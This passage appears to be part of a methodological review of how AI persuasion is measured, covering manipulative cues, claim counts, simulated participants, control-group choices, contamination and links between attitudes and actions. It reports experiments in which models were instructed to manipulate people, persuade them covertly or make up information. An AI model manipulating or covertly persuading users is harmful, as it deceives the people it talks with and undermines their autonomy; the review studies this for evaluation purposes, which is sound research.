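Hackenburg and colleagues also had a model with web search check all 466,769 claims. It rated 81% of them as more accurate than inaccurate. But the changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When the newer version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions. The most persuasive combinations of settings moved attitudes by 15.9 points, and 30% of the claims in those conversations were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16%.

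The false claims were probably a by-product. Conditions with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. When they told one model to make up information, it became slightly less persuasive, though not significantly so. This was a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

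A count of claims is therefore of limited use for detecting harmful manipulation. It may predict which of two versions of a chatbot will change political attitudes more, but a chatbot that gives people true and relevant facts will also score highly. An evaluator would also need to check whether the claims are true.

The two sets of experiments are compatible. Hackenburg and colleagues' results would explain the similar outcomes if Gemini gave people about as much information in the manipulation group as in the goal-only group. Google DeepMind's researchers analyzed cues, not claims, so their results can't show whether it did.

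### Can language models stand in for participants?

An output-only test can also use another language model to play a person and record that simulated person's opinions. This makes it practical to run many trials and to test material that would be hard to justify showing to real people. The design in *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM* (2025), a thesis project, called for more than 135,000 persuasion attempts per model, some of them using targeted propaganda. The thesis argues that language models are valid substitutes for human skeptics because they have learned from vast amounts of human writing. Researchers can check this by giving people and models the same material and comparing their responses.

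#### Effects on the persuader

Google DeepMind's researchers generated synthetic conversations about policy in which a language model played participants with high or low expertise and high or low resistance. The search model found manipulative cues in 64.5% of Gemini's replies when Gemini had instructions to manipulate and in 22.3% when it had only a goal. Both figures are more than double those from conversations with people, but in both sets of conversations the cues were more common when Gemini had instructions to manipulate.

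The researchers think the difference probably arises because real and simulated participants behave differently in conversation. They also note that they could prompt the model to act more adversarially in the simulations, which had no human participants to protect, than in the human studies. If they did, the prompts would account for some of the increase. Either way, the cue rate in simulated conversations can't be used to estimate the rate users would encounter.

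#### Whether simulated people change their minds in the same way

*LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest comparison of individuals. The researchers asked 391 people in the United Kingdom for their views on universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football and weight-loss drugs. For each topic, participants read three Reddit comments, gave their view again on a five-step scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and ranked the comments by how convincing they were. The researchers then had six language models play each participant. Each model received the participant's demographic details, personality scores, familiarity with the topic and starting view, and the same comments.

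On average, five of the six models showed no significant lean in either direction, but errors in opposite directions cancel out in an average. For individual people, the models' answers were off by 0.64 to 0.90 of a step. The simulated views changed more often than people's actual views did, but by smaller amounts, and most of the models chose strong agreement or disagreement too rarely.

The models were worst at identifying which comments people found convincing. For all six models, the correlation between the model's ranking and that of the person it was simulating was close to zero. Real participants disagreed with one another about the comments, whereas each model tended to rank the same ones highly regardless of whom it was simulating. Using these models to pick a chatbot's most persuasive arguments would have worked about as well as guessing.

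The starting views were essential to the predictions. When the models had to infer them from a person's demographics and personality, all six got the distribution of views wrong, and their predictions of the final views failed too. Removing the demographic and personality details made no consistent difference. Pohl and colleagues warn that long simulations may therefore become less realistic as they go on, since each round starts from views the models produced in the round before.

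*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) also found differences in what persuades people and models, using data from an online forum where people post an opinion and then confirm whether a reply changed their mind. The same features of a reply had the strongest influence on both, but models gave more weight than people did to formatting, staying on topic and signs of credibility, and less to new content, assertive language and emotional appeals. A simulated audience may therefore be least reliable for testing appeals to fear and guilt, which were among the most common cues in Google DeepMind's conversations.

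Every model also became harder to persuade when it was told to judge the exchange as an outside observer instead of playing the person who had posted the opinion. A chatbot's measured persuasiveness could therefore rise or fall with the instructions given to the simulated person.

#### Reliance on advice

There is less evidence on whether simulated people rely on advice as real people do. Pohl and colleagues cite an experiment by Rieger and Roesler in which people and language models made an estimate, received advice and could then revise their estimate. The models moved toward the advice far more readily than the people did, varied less and rarely kept their first answer. If that holds more widely, simulations will exaggerate how much people rely on AI, including how often they follow bad advice.

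Simulated users can also behave differently from real people in tasks that don't involve persuasion. *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026) repeated with real people an experiment that had used GPT-4o to imitate users with different writing preferences, and the results differed widely. The paper attributes part of the gap to habits that a simulation could easily miss, such as settling for a good-enough result.

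#### Whether simulations rank persuaders correctly

Even when a developer only wants to know which of two models is more persuasive, the choice of simulated person can affect the answer. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) compared an ordinary language model with one that tracked a person's beliefs through a Bayesian network, a set of linked statements with a probability attached to each. Changing the simulated person changed how leading models ranked as persuaders. The ordinary model also responded too readily to a crude persuader, shifting by +0.076, while the network version shifted by −0.069. The network version scored higher for human-likeness, 81.3 to 64.7, but a language model gave those scores, so they are not independent evidence that it behaves like a person.

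A bot that stands in for a person but responds only to logic would not register the influence of rhetoric. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore and Cooper, 2026), people and OpenAI's o3 model tried to persuade a target to choose one of three policy proposals by revealing selected information. The target was a bot that made only rational inferences in one experiment and a person in two others. When the target was a person, o3 outperformed the human persuaders. Moore and Cooper think it may have done so through rhetoric, without reasoning explicitly about what the target knew.

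The best result for simulation comes from predicting the results of whole experiments. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), a review of how researchers validate such simulations, describes a project in which GPT-4 predicted the outcomes of 70 survey experiments. Its predictions correlated at about 0.85 to 0.94 with the average effects measured in people, so a language model can be quite good at predicting which treatments will have larger effects.

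Predictions can correlate highly with true effects and still be wrong about their size. If the true effects of three messages are 1, 2 and 3 points and a model predicts 3, 6 and 9, the correlation is perfect although every prediction is three times too large. Pohl and colleagues cite work by Cui and colleagues in which language models reproduced the main findings of psychology and management experiments but with consistently larger effects. The order of the predictions may be all a researcher needs to screen 50 messages before a human study, but judging whether a model's influence is large enough to be dangerous also requires accurate sizes.

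### Which outputs predict which outcomes

| Output measure | What it helps to predict | What it does not reliably predict |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulative cues | Whether the model has instructions to manipulate | How many people change their belief, sign a petition or donate |
| Checkable claims | Which instructions change political attitudes most, on average | Whether the claims are true, or whether people will act |
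| Simulated people with real starting views | The average view after reading arguments, for some models | Which arguments convince a given person |
| Predicted results of whole experiments | Which treatments have larger average effects | The exact size of an effect |

The successful predictions all concern averages over many people, and most concern attitudes. Actions may have different predictors. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* reports that information, the strongest predictor of attitude change, does not drive action.

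The most defensible use of these measures is to help developers decide where to spend a limited budget for human studies. If a new version of a chatbot makes twice as many checkable claims as the last one, the developer has good reason to test its effect on political attitudes. If it uses more manipulative cues, that alone may justify retraining it, because manipulation wrongs people even when it fails to change their minds. But a low cue rate doesn't show that a model has little influence. In the policy studies, Gemini used cues in fewer than one reply in ten when it was given only a goal, yet it flipped 46% of the people who initially opposed its position, compared with 31% for the cards.

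## What should the AI be compared with?

How persuasive an AI system looks depends partly on what the control group gets, as with the weaker finance cards in Google DeepMind's experiments.

Researchers mostly choose from six kinds of control condition, and each lets them answer a different question.

| What the control group gets | What researchers learn from the comparison |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Whether the AI changes people more than leaving them alone |
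| A neutral chat with an AI | Whether the content of the conversation matters, beyond the experience of chatting |
| Static information | What conversation and tailoring add to a list of facts |
| Existing public material | Whether an organization would gain by replacing what it already uses |
| A human | Whether the AI outperforms people at the same task |
| The same AI with one ingredient removed | Which part of the treatment produces the effect |

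Suppose support for a policy rises by 1 point among people who get nothing, by 2 points after a neutral chat, by 7 points after a leaflet and by 9 points after a persuasive chatbot. The chatbot's effect is 8 points compared with nothing, 7 compared with the neutral chat and 2 compared with the leaflet. All three figures are correct, so a company could report the first to advertise the chatbot or the last to make it seem harmless.

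### Nothing, or the leaflet people already get

A trial on vaccination against human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes cervical and other cancers, used two of these controls. Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination*, recruited 1,297 parents in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom. Each had a child who was old enough for the vaccine but, as far as the parent knew, hadn't had it. On average, parents rated their chance of vaccinating the child within a year at 27 on a scale from 0 to 100.

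About a week later, one group of parents got no message. Another read their own government's HPV material, which was 589 to 680 words long. The other two groups talked with GPT-4o, which the researchers had instructed to encourage vaccination and given each parent's main reason for hesitating. One version of the chatbot wrote in its usual style, often with paragraphs and bullet points, and the other wrote at most three sentences per message. Everyone in the reading and chatbot groups had to spend at least three minutes on the task.

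They report the results as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. Compared with no message, the government leaflet raised parents' intention to vaccinate by 0.53, the usual chatbot by 0.48 and the brief chatbot by 0.33. Without the leaflet group, the study would have looked like a clear success for AI. The gap between the leaflet and the usual chatbot is well within the margin of error, so the trial doesn't prove that the leaflet is better, but it gives a health service little reason to replace it.

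After 45 days, only the parents who had read the government material still had a stronger intention to vaccinate their child than the no-message group (*d* = 0.17). None of the treatments increased the number of parents who reported vaccinating their child.

Unequal dropout could have made the chatbots look better than they were. Among parents who started the second survey, 39 in one chatbot group and 33 in the other left before giving their answer, compared with 9 in the reading group and 11 in the no-message group. A conversation takes more effort than reading a leaflet, and the parents who left were slightly more hesitant about vaccines at the start. The researchers kept all 1,297 parents in the analysis and filled in the missing answers with statistical estimates. This is reasonable, but it works only if the parents who left would have answered like similar parents who stayed.

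#### Matching the time spent

Sehgal and colleagues contrast their result with an American trial by Xu and colleagues, in which a GPT-4 chatbot did beat a government brochure. Parents in that trial spent much longer with the chatbot than with the brochure, so the extra time may explain some of the difference.

Researchers should equalize the time if they want to know whether three minutes of conversation does more than three minutes of reading. If they want to know whether offering a chatbot does more than offering a leaflet, they can let parents stop when they like, and the result will include any effect of the chatbot holding their attention longer. Sehgal and colleagues set only a minimum time, and parents spent 69 seconds longer with the usual chatbot than with the leaflet, but the chatbot still did no better.

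#### Usual care

In medicine, researchers often compare a new treatment with "usual care", the care patients would have got anyway. Hou and colleagues (2025) did this in *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake*, a study of parents of middle school girls in China. One group could use an HPV chatbot whenever they wanted for two weeks. By the end, 49.1% of that group had consulted a health professional about the vaccine, compared with 17.6% of the usual-care group.

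That is a large effect on what parents did, and the comparison is the one a school needs when deciding whether to add a chatbot to its current program. But the chatbot group also got information, two weeks of access and a reason to keep the vaccine in mind, and the trial can't separate the effects of these from the benefit of conversation. A weekly text message with a link to a leaflet might have achieved much of the same result. The proportion of parents willing to vaccinate fell by a few points in both groups, with no significant difference between them, so the chatbot probably didn't work by persuading reluctant parents.

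### A fact sheet about an event only days old

Government leaflets on vaccines benefit from years of research and testing. No such material exists just after a shocking event, and a chatbot has few facts to draw on. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, ran one experiment starting three days after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and another starting six days after the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. The two experiments included 1,514 American adults who held a conspiratorial view of one of the events.

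One group talked with a Google Gemini model that tried to reduce their belief. A second group read a fact sheet, which according to New Atlas contained 15 pieces of information with citations. A third talked with the AI about whether cats or dogs make better companions. The table shows the effect on participants' belief in the theory they had described, in points on a 0-to-100 scale. The last row is the first row minus the second.

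| Comparison | Trump | Kirk |
|---|---|---|
| Debunking chat against unrelated chat | −6.95 | −7.48 |
| Debunking chat against fact sheet | −5.60 | −6.48 |
| Fact sheet against unrelated chat | −1.35 | −1.00 |

The chatbot clearly outperformed the fact sheet, unlike in the HPV trial. New Atlas repeated Cornell University's statement that the chatbot was roughly five to seven times as effective, which is the first row divided by the last. The difference in points is safer to quote, because a ratio is unreliable when the bottom number is close to zero. In the Trump experiment, the 95% confidence interval for the gap between the chatbot and the fact sheet runs from 1.5 to 9.7 points. If the fact sheet had lowered belief by 3 points instead of 1.35, which is well within the uncertainty, the chatbot would have been a little over twice as effective.

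In the Kirk experiment, the choice of control also affected the result for trust in the official explanation. The chatbot raised trust by 5.13 points compared with the unrelated chat, but by 2.20 points compared with the fact sheet, and the second difference was not statistically significant. A fact sheet may be enough to tell people what officials believe happened, even if it does little to weaken their belief in their own theory.

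The fact sheet and the chatbot differed in content as well as format. Costello and colleagues analyzed the chatbot's messages and found that it relied less on facts and logic in the Trump conversations than in earlier ones about well-known conspiracy theories. It used more of its sentences to point out how little anyone knew yet, ask about the participant's reasoning and stress the need for reliable sources. A list of facts contains none of this, so we can't tell from the experiment how the same material would have worked as a static text.

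The researchers combined the two control groups for their later surveys. After a second attempt on Trump's life two months later, people from the debunking group had about half the odds of believing that the truth would stay hidden from most people, compared with the combined control group. A similar survey after the Kirk experiment, about a mass shooting at a church in Michigan, found no such effect. Combining the groups gives a study more participants to compare with, but the result is an average of two comparisons, and one of these control groups had already read facts about the first event.

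### Wikipedia as a baseline

Researchers can't always find a neutral source to compare an AI system with. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,912 people to read summaries of two events in American history, the 1919 general strike in Seattle and the 1968 student protests for courses on the history of people of color. The summaries came from Wikipedia or from GPT-4o. The researchers prompted GPT-4o to write some of its summaries from a liberal or a conservative perspective, and left the others in its default framing. All the summaries were factually accurate. Participants then answered questions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, and the researchers scored their answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

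| Summary | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | +0.10 |
| GPT-4o, liberal prompt | 3.67 | +0.21 |
| GPT-4o, conservative prompt | 3.36 | −0.11 |

Shu and colleagues attribute the default summaries' effect to a latent liberal bias in GPT-4o, meaning one that appears without anyone asking for it. The effect is small, equivalent to 2.5 points on a 0-to-100 scale. The evidence for it comes from the sample as a whole, since it was not significant among liberals, moderates or conservatives separately.

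The two sources led readers to different opinions, but the comparison can't show which source is biased, because a slightly conservative Wikipedia article would produce the same gap as a slightly liberal chatbot. The researchers' other evidence for a liberal lean is that GPT-4o tended to frame its default summaries of many similar events in a liberal way. The experiment also doesn't show whether either text changed people's opinions compared with reading nothing.

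The choice of baseline even affects which prompt looks stronger. Compared with Wikipedia, the liberal prompt moved opinion by 0.21 and the conservative prompt by 0.11. Compared with GPT-4o's default, the figures were 0.10 and 0.21. The comparison with the default is the right one for studying how a user's prompt changes the model's influence, while the comparison with Wikipedia is right for studying what happens when students switch from Wikipedia to ChatGPT. For that purpose, Wikipedia doesn't need to be neutral.

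### Human persuaders who have a reason to try

Human persuaders in earlier studies often had little reason to try hard. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg and colleagues recruited better persuaders and paid them for success. Their four experiments included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

In the first three experiments, participants in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation with a persuader. The researchers didn't tell them whether the persuader was a human or an AI system. A control group talked with GPT-4o about a neutral topic, so the researchers could measure how much each kind of persuader changed participants' agreement and how much more the AI changed it.

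| Human persuaders | Pay and preparation | Effect compared with neutral chat | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | £12 an hour, and £10 for the top tenth | 4.7 pp | 8.2 pp |
| 87 tournament winners | £24 an hour, about £8 in bonuses per conversation, prizes up to £1,000 | 7.2 pp | 5.6 pp |
| 56 elite debaters | £30 an hour, similar bonuses and prizes, about 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 pp | 4.6 pp |
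| 19 professional canvassers | £140 an hour, the same prizes, the issues a week ahead | 6.9 pp | 5.9 pp |

The tournament winners were roughly the top tenth of 1,154 laypeople who had competed over four rounds. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four had been world champions. The debaters also chose the policies that everyone argued for. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

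The gap narrowed from 8.2 to 4.6 percentage points as the opponents improved, so a study using only random laypeople would have greatly overstated the AI's lead over skilled people. Still, when the researchers estimated an effect for each human persuader in the first two experiments, none did better than the AI's average.

The AI moved attitudes about 13 points more than a neutral chat did, and 4.6 points more than an elite debater did. For someone worried about political campaigns, the first figure is more relevant where the AI would reach people nobody would otherwise have talked to, and the second where it would replace a human persuader.

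#### Coaching the humans and slowing the AI

Hackenburg and colleagues then tried to narrow the AI's lead by coaching the human debaters. Forty-three debaters returned and spent about eight hours with a coaching tool. They could practice against the AI that had beaten them, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more factual claims, but their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, which could be due to chance. The AI's lead fell from 6.0 to 4.1 points in this analysis, which estimates the AI's effect separately for each experiment.

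Slowing the AI and shortening its replies made a much bigger difference. The AI normally replied in under a second with 294 words on average, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to about the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). The slowed AI is an example of the last kind of control in the opening table, because it is the same system without one of its advantages.

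The restriction also cut the AI's factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while accurate claims alone explained 75%. The researchers plotted claims on a logarithmic scale, so going from 10 claims to 20 was associated with about the same gain as going from 20 to 40. After adjusting for the number of claims, they found no significant difference in persuasiveness between AI and human persuaders.

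This is strong evidence that the AI's lead depends on how much it can write in the time available. It doesn't show whether the claims themselves persuade people, because the restriction also changed the length of messages and the wait between them. People also rated the slowed AI's arguments as weaker and felt less understood by it.

The rules of the chat platform may also have favored the AI. The researchers disabled copying and pasting so that nobody could paste in AI-written text, and human persuaders couldn't type while waiting for a reply. Both rules made the comparison more controlled, but a professional working online could normally paste in a prepared answer. The persuaders were also all strangers to the people they talked with, and a doctor or a friend might be harder for an AI system to beat.

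#### Raising money for charity

In the fourth experiment, the AI and 18 canvassers asked people to give part of a £1 study bonus to Save the Children. The researchers chose a charity the canvassers knew well, since the canvassers' firm had raised £824,297 for it between 2016 and 2023. The AI was Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, with instructions to explain what a single donation achieves.

The canvassers raised donations by 6.6 percentage points of the bonus compared with a neutral chat, and the AI raised them by 21.3. The AI's lead was 14.7 points, or about 15 pence per person, with an interval from 11.3 to 18.1 points. More people gave something after talking with the AI, and those who gave also gave more. This lead is much better established than the researchers' summary that the AI was more than three times as effective, which has the same weakness as the ratio for the fact sheet.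 The canvassers' own effect could plausibly be anything from 1.5 to 11.6 points, so the true ratio might be two or ten.

### Removing one ingredient at a time

Comparing an AI with a leaflet or a canvasser shows whether the AI does better, but rarely why, because the two differ in so many ways. To find the cause, researchers can compare the AI with a version that lacks one feature, which engineers call an ablation. If the effect is smaller without that feature, the feature contributed to it.

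*Just the facts* applies this method to the conversations that reduced belief in conspiracy theories. Costello, Pennycook and Rand thought the effect might come from the evidence the AI supplied, from people's trust in a seemingly neutral machine, from the friendly back-and-forth, or from the way they had measured belief. They ran two experiments with 2,193 Americans. In the first, they compared the original dialogue with seven variations. The table shows how far belief fell in each group on a 0-to-100 scale.

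| Version of the dialogue | What changed | Fall in belief |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Nothing | 10.9 |
| Inform only | The AI gave facts and counterarguments but had no instruction to persuade | 11.6 |
| Short | The AI wrote about half as many words | 13.8 |
| Goal disclosed | Participants knew the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Debate | The researchers presented the exchange as a debate | 11.9 |
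| General statement | The statement participants rated left out their own evidence | 13.3 |
| Earlier rating | Participants rated their belief before explaining their evidence | 10.3 |
| No facts | The AI had to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the "no facts" version did significantly worse than the original. In that version the AI still told people that their theory was false, but its effect was about two-thirds smaller, so it is unlikely that people changed their minds mainly because a computer disagreed with them. Participants who knew the AI's aim changed their minds about as much as those who didn't, which suggests that a warning label might not protect people.

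The other six results are less precise than the table suggests. Each comparison had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 6 or 7 points, which is more than half the original effect, so a feature responsible for a quarter of the effect could easily have gone undetected. The experiment shows, as the researchers conclude, that none of these features is necessary for a large effect, but several could still contribute to it.

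It is also hard to remove facts without changing anything else. In the "no facts" version, specific factual claims fell from about 13 per conversation to fewer than one, and the AI instead used stories, analogies and appeals to think about the people affected. It also dropped sources and precise details. Costello, Pennycook and Rand acknowledge that they removed several features at once, so the result compares an argument from evidence with an argument from stories and feelings. In their other analyses, stories and emotional appeals were not associated with any additional persuasion, which suggests that the AI was less persuasive mainly because the evidence was missing.

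#### One message instead of a conversation

The second experiment tested whether a conversation is needed to reduce belief. Belief fell by 14.6 points after the full dialogue, by 11.8 after a single message that the AI wrote for that participant, and by 1.4 after a chat on an unrelated topic. The researchers estimate that the single message had 79% of the dialogue's effect, with a plausible range from 58% to 101%.

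This helps to explain why the fact sheet on the Trump and Kirk shootings had so little effect. Like the single message, it was a static text, but it wasn't tailored to the reader. Tailoring may therefore matter more than conversation when people's beliefs vary as much as conspiracy theories do. Parents' worries about a vaccine are probably more alike, and a government leaflet can answer the common ones in advance. No experiment has tested this explanation directly, and the studies also differ in their models, topics and lengths.

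The short version of the dialogue contained about a third fewer claims than the original (17.7 compared with 26.2), yet belief fell at least as much. This result is harder to reconcile with the work on human persuaders, where Hackenburg and colleagues found that restricting an AI to fewer claims made it much less persuasive. But their restriction removed about two-thirds of the claims and also slowed the replies. If persuasion depends on the logarithm of the number of claims, losing a third of them should reduce it much less than losing two-thirds, perhaps by too little for *Just the facts* to detect. The type of belief could also matter. A believer in a particular conspiracy theory may need only the one fact that answers their main reason for believing it, whereas someone weighing up a policy may respond to the number of arguments.

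### When the control group uses AI too

Contamination, or AI use in the control group, shrinks the measured effect of the AI. If everyone benefits equally from the AI, researchers can calculate by how much:

observed difference = (share of the AI group who use AI − share of the control group who use AI) × true effect

Suppose the true effect of using the tool is 10 points, 90% of the AI group use it, and 30% of the control group secretly use something similar. The researchers will observe an effect of (0.9 − 0.3) × 10 = 6 points. In a safety study, this underestimate is dangerous because a model that makes harmful work much easier will seem to make it only somewhat easier.

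Researchers who know how many people in each group used AI can correct for this by dividing the observed difference in outcomes by the difference in the share of each group that used AI, here 6 ÷ 0.6 = 10. The corrected figure applies to people whose use of AI depended on which group they were in. It also relies on accurate records of who used AI, and participants who broke the rules may not admit it.

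#### Keeping AI out

Besides blocking pasting, researchers can screen participants and their answers. *Just the facts* used a test to keep out automated programs and a language model to flag written answers that seemed to come from an AI. None of these precautions stops someone from reading a chatbot's answer on a second screen and typing it out.

Recording participants' work is more reliable. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) describes an experiment in which five people tried to reproduce the computations in 20 scientific papers, sometimes with an AI agent and sometimes by hand. The researchers recorded detailed logs of both kinds of session and made them public. These logs would reveal an AI tool in a session that was supposed to be manual, if the participant used it in the recorded terminal. The researchers' main reason for the logs, however, was that participants know whether they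 have an AI tool, and someone who expects it to help may try harder with it or give up sooner without it. That risk was greater than usual here because all five participants were coauthors of the paper.

Supervising participants gets harder as a study gets longer. During the 45 days after the HPV trial, parents in every group could read their government's website or ask a chatbot about the vaccine, and most were already at least moderately familiar with AI. The control group catching up could explain some of the later narrowing between the groups.

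#### Search engines with AI built in

*STREAM (ChemBio)* quotes a definition from Paskov, Byun and colleagues that measures uplift "relative to status quo tools (e.g. internet search)", and those tools now include AI. If researchers turn the AI features off or block the sites that offer them, they measure what AI adds to a world without it, which is the right comparison for estimating the technology's total effect. If they leave the features on, they measure what a new model adds to the help people already have, which is closer to what a developer needs to know before releasing it. The second figure will usually be smaller. If each release is only slightly better than the last, that figure can stay small while the total effect keeps growing, so a developer that used only this comparison could miss a large increase over several years.

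#### Models that change during a study

A company may also update its model while a study is running. If the old version moves people by 8 points and the new one by 12, and half the participants talk with each, the estimated effect will be 10 points, which is wrong for both versions. The risk is lower when researchers can choose a specific version in advance and keep using it. Sehgal and colleagues used a release of GPT-4o dated November 20, 2024, throughout the HPV trial.

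Researchers often change models on purpose between experiments. Costello, Pennycook and Rand used GPT-4 in the first experiment of *Just the facts* and GPT-5.2 in the second. Belief fell by 10.9 points after the full dialogue in the first experiment and by 14.6 points in the second. The difference can't be attributed entirely to the newer model, because the participants and some of the procedures also changed. Comparisons within each experiment remain valid because people in all its groups took part under the same conditions.

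The researchers also recruited the first experiment's participants in two waves and changed two sentences of the "no facts" instructions between waves. When something changes partway through a study, researchers can compare the groups separately before and after the change if they recorded the version and date of every conversation. They have no such record for the chatbots that control participants use on their own. If those chatbots improve during the study, the measured effect will shrink even though the tested model hasn't changed.

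## Do changed beliefs lead to changed actions?

Most persuasion experiments measure their outcome with ratings, but fears about persuasive AI are mainly about what people do, such as how they vote, what they buy and whom they cheat. Ratings can change without a matching change in behavior. In the HPV trial, parents who talked with a chatbot reported a stronger intention to vaccinate their child, but they were no more likely to report later that they had done so.

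Researchers can measure an outcome close to the act they care about or far from it.

| Outcome | Example | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude | Rating support for a petition from 1 to 7 | Whether people's stated view changed | Whether they care enough to act |
| Intention | Rating how willing you are to apologize | Whether people expect to act | Whether they will when the moment comes |
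| Hypothetical choice | Choosing a product for an imagined shopper | Which option people prefer | Whether they would spend their own money on it |
| Act with a small cost | Signing a petition by name, giving up 50 pence, lying for a few cents | Whether people will do something real | Whether the effect holds when more is at stake |
| Consequential act | Vaccinating a child, voting, investing savings | Whether the feared or hoped-for result occurs | Often why it occurred |

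Attitude scales are popular because they are cheap and can detect a small change in every participant. But a rating has no consequences for the person giving it, so people can easily give the one they think the researcher wants. Real acts are harder to fake, but they depend on things other than belief, such as how convenient the act is and whether anyone asks the person to do it. Consequential acts are rare and take time to happen, and researchers can't ethically induce the most harmful ones.

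### Signing a real petition

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* reports two experiments, the largest so far to measure both attitudes and real political acts. Tappin, Hackenburg and three co-authors collected 17,950 responses from 14,779 adults in the United Kingdom, some of whom took part in both experiments. The experiments used real petitions, such as one opposing facial recognition and one calling for seats in parliament to be allocated in proportion to votes, whereas Google DeepMind's researchers had used invented campaign groups.

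Participants rated their support for one petition and for the organization behind it, then chatted by text with an AI model for an average of seven minutes. In the treatment groups, the researchers instructed the model to persuade the participant to sign without revealing that aim. About a fifth of participants were in the control group and talked with an AI about a neutral topic such as recycling. Everyone could then sign the petition. The researchers counted people as having signed only if they entered their first name, last name and email address, agreed to receive updates from the organization, and clicked a button.

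| Outcome | Effect compared with the neutral chat |
|---|---|
| **First experiment (September 2025, 8,000 people)** | |
| Signed the petition | +12.8 pp |
| Share of study bonus donated to the organization | +4.9 pp, or about 8 pence |
| Kept donations with the organization instead of switching to another charity | +11.3 pp |
| Clicks in a dull task that earned the organization 3 pence per click | +2.3 clicks, or about 7 pence |
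| **Second experiment (March 2026, 9,950 people)** | |
| Signed the petition | +19.7 pp |
| Gave a 25-pence allocation to the organization | +6.1 pp |

The result for clicks is the weakest, and it is no longer statistically significant when a petition about child poverty is excluded. The effects on donations are also modest, perhaps because the models were instructed to win signatures. When Hackenburg and colleagues had an AI ask directly for donations to Save the Children, people gave 21.3 percentage points more of their bonus.

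The second experiment also had two new petitions and new instructions designed to get people to act, so the rise from 12.8 to 19.7 points doesn't measure how much AI improved in six months. The new instructions probably explain only part of the rise, because one set of instructions, which told the model to give facts about the issue, appeared in both experiments, and its effect on signing still rose from about 12 points to 16.

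Both figures include the effect of spending several minutes on the petition's subject, since the control group spent that time on something else. Neither experiment had a group that discussed the petition with an AI that wasn't trying to persuade them, so some of the extra signatures may have come from people who would have signed after any reminder of the cause.

### Did the most persuasive conversations win the most signatures?

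On average, the AI changed both attitudes and actions. Tappin and his co-authors also tested whether the versions of the AI that changed attitudes most won the most signatures. The first experiment had 15 versions, which combined five models with three kinds of instructions. The correlation between a version's effect on support for the petition and its effect on signing was 0.05, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect positive one. In the second experiment, the correlation across eight sets of instructions was 0.18. The researchers conclude that studies of attitudes may be a poor guide to behavior.

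The correlations alone can't support much of that conclusion, because 15 points are very few. A standard way to find the uncertainty is to transform the correlation *r* so that its error depends only on the number of points, *n*:

z = arctanh(r), with standard error 1 / √(n − 3)

For *r* = 0.05 and *n* = 15, *z* is 0.05 and its standard error is 0.29. The 95% interval for *z* runs from −0.52 to 0.62, which converts back to correlations from −0.47 to 0.55. For the second experiment, the 95% interval for the correlation runs from −0.60 to 0.79. The data are compatible with no link or with a moderate link in either direction.

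Random error also moves correlations like these closer to zero. Each version in the first experiment had only about 430 participants, so chance could raise or lower its signing rate by up to about 5 percentage points.

The researchers compared versions of the AI, so the result doesn't show whether participants whose support rose were more likely to sign than those whose support didn't. They may have been, even if the versions that raised support most didn't lead to more signatures overall than the others.

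#### The effect of information

The comparison between sets of instructions is better evidence, because the researchers assigned them at random. In the first experiment, instructions to give facts about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations (a measure of the typical spread in people's answers). Instructions drawn at random from a pool of 200 raised it by 0.07. Although the factual instructions changed attitudes almost three times as much, they did not raise signing any more. They raised it by 12 points, compared with 13 for the randomly drawn instructions.

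In the second experiment, the researchers tested eight strategies with about 1,000 people each:

- giving facts about the issue
- giving evidence that individual actions make a difference
- stirring empathy and outrage
- helping the person plan when and how to act
- describing the person as someone who acts on their values
- asking for a series of growing commitments
- getting the person to imagine regretting inaction
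- letting the model choose from all of these

The factual strategy changed attitudes the most but increased signing the least, by 16.2 points. The combined strategy increased signing the most, by 23.7 points, followed by planning at 21.2 and growing commitments at 20.6.

The other seven strategies averaged about 20 points, about 4 more than the factual one, with a margin of error of roughly 3 on the difference. Facts were probably a little worse at winning signatures, but still useful, since even the weakest strategy had two-thirds of the effect of the strongest. The strategies' effects on attitudes varied much more, from 0.02 to 0.25 standard deviations.

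Participants' own reports fit this pattern. In the first experiment, the versions of the AI that people said they learned most from also changed attitudes most, with a correlation of 0.87. The correlation between reported learning and signing was −0.15. The intervals, calculated as before, are 0.64 to 0.96 and −0.61 to 0.39, which don't overlap. The 15 data points therefore show that reported learning goes with attitude change much more closely than with signing, but they are too few to show that attitude change and signing are unrelated.

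#### Persuading doubters and mobilizing supporters

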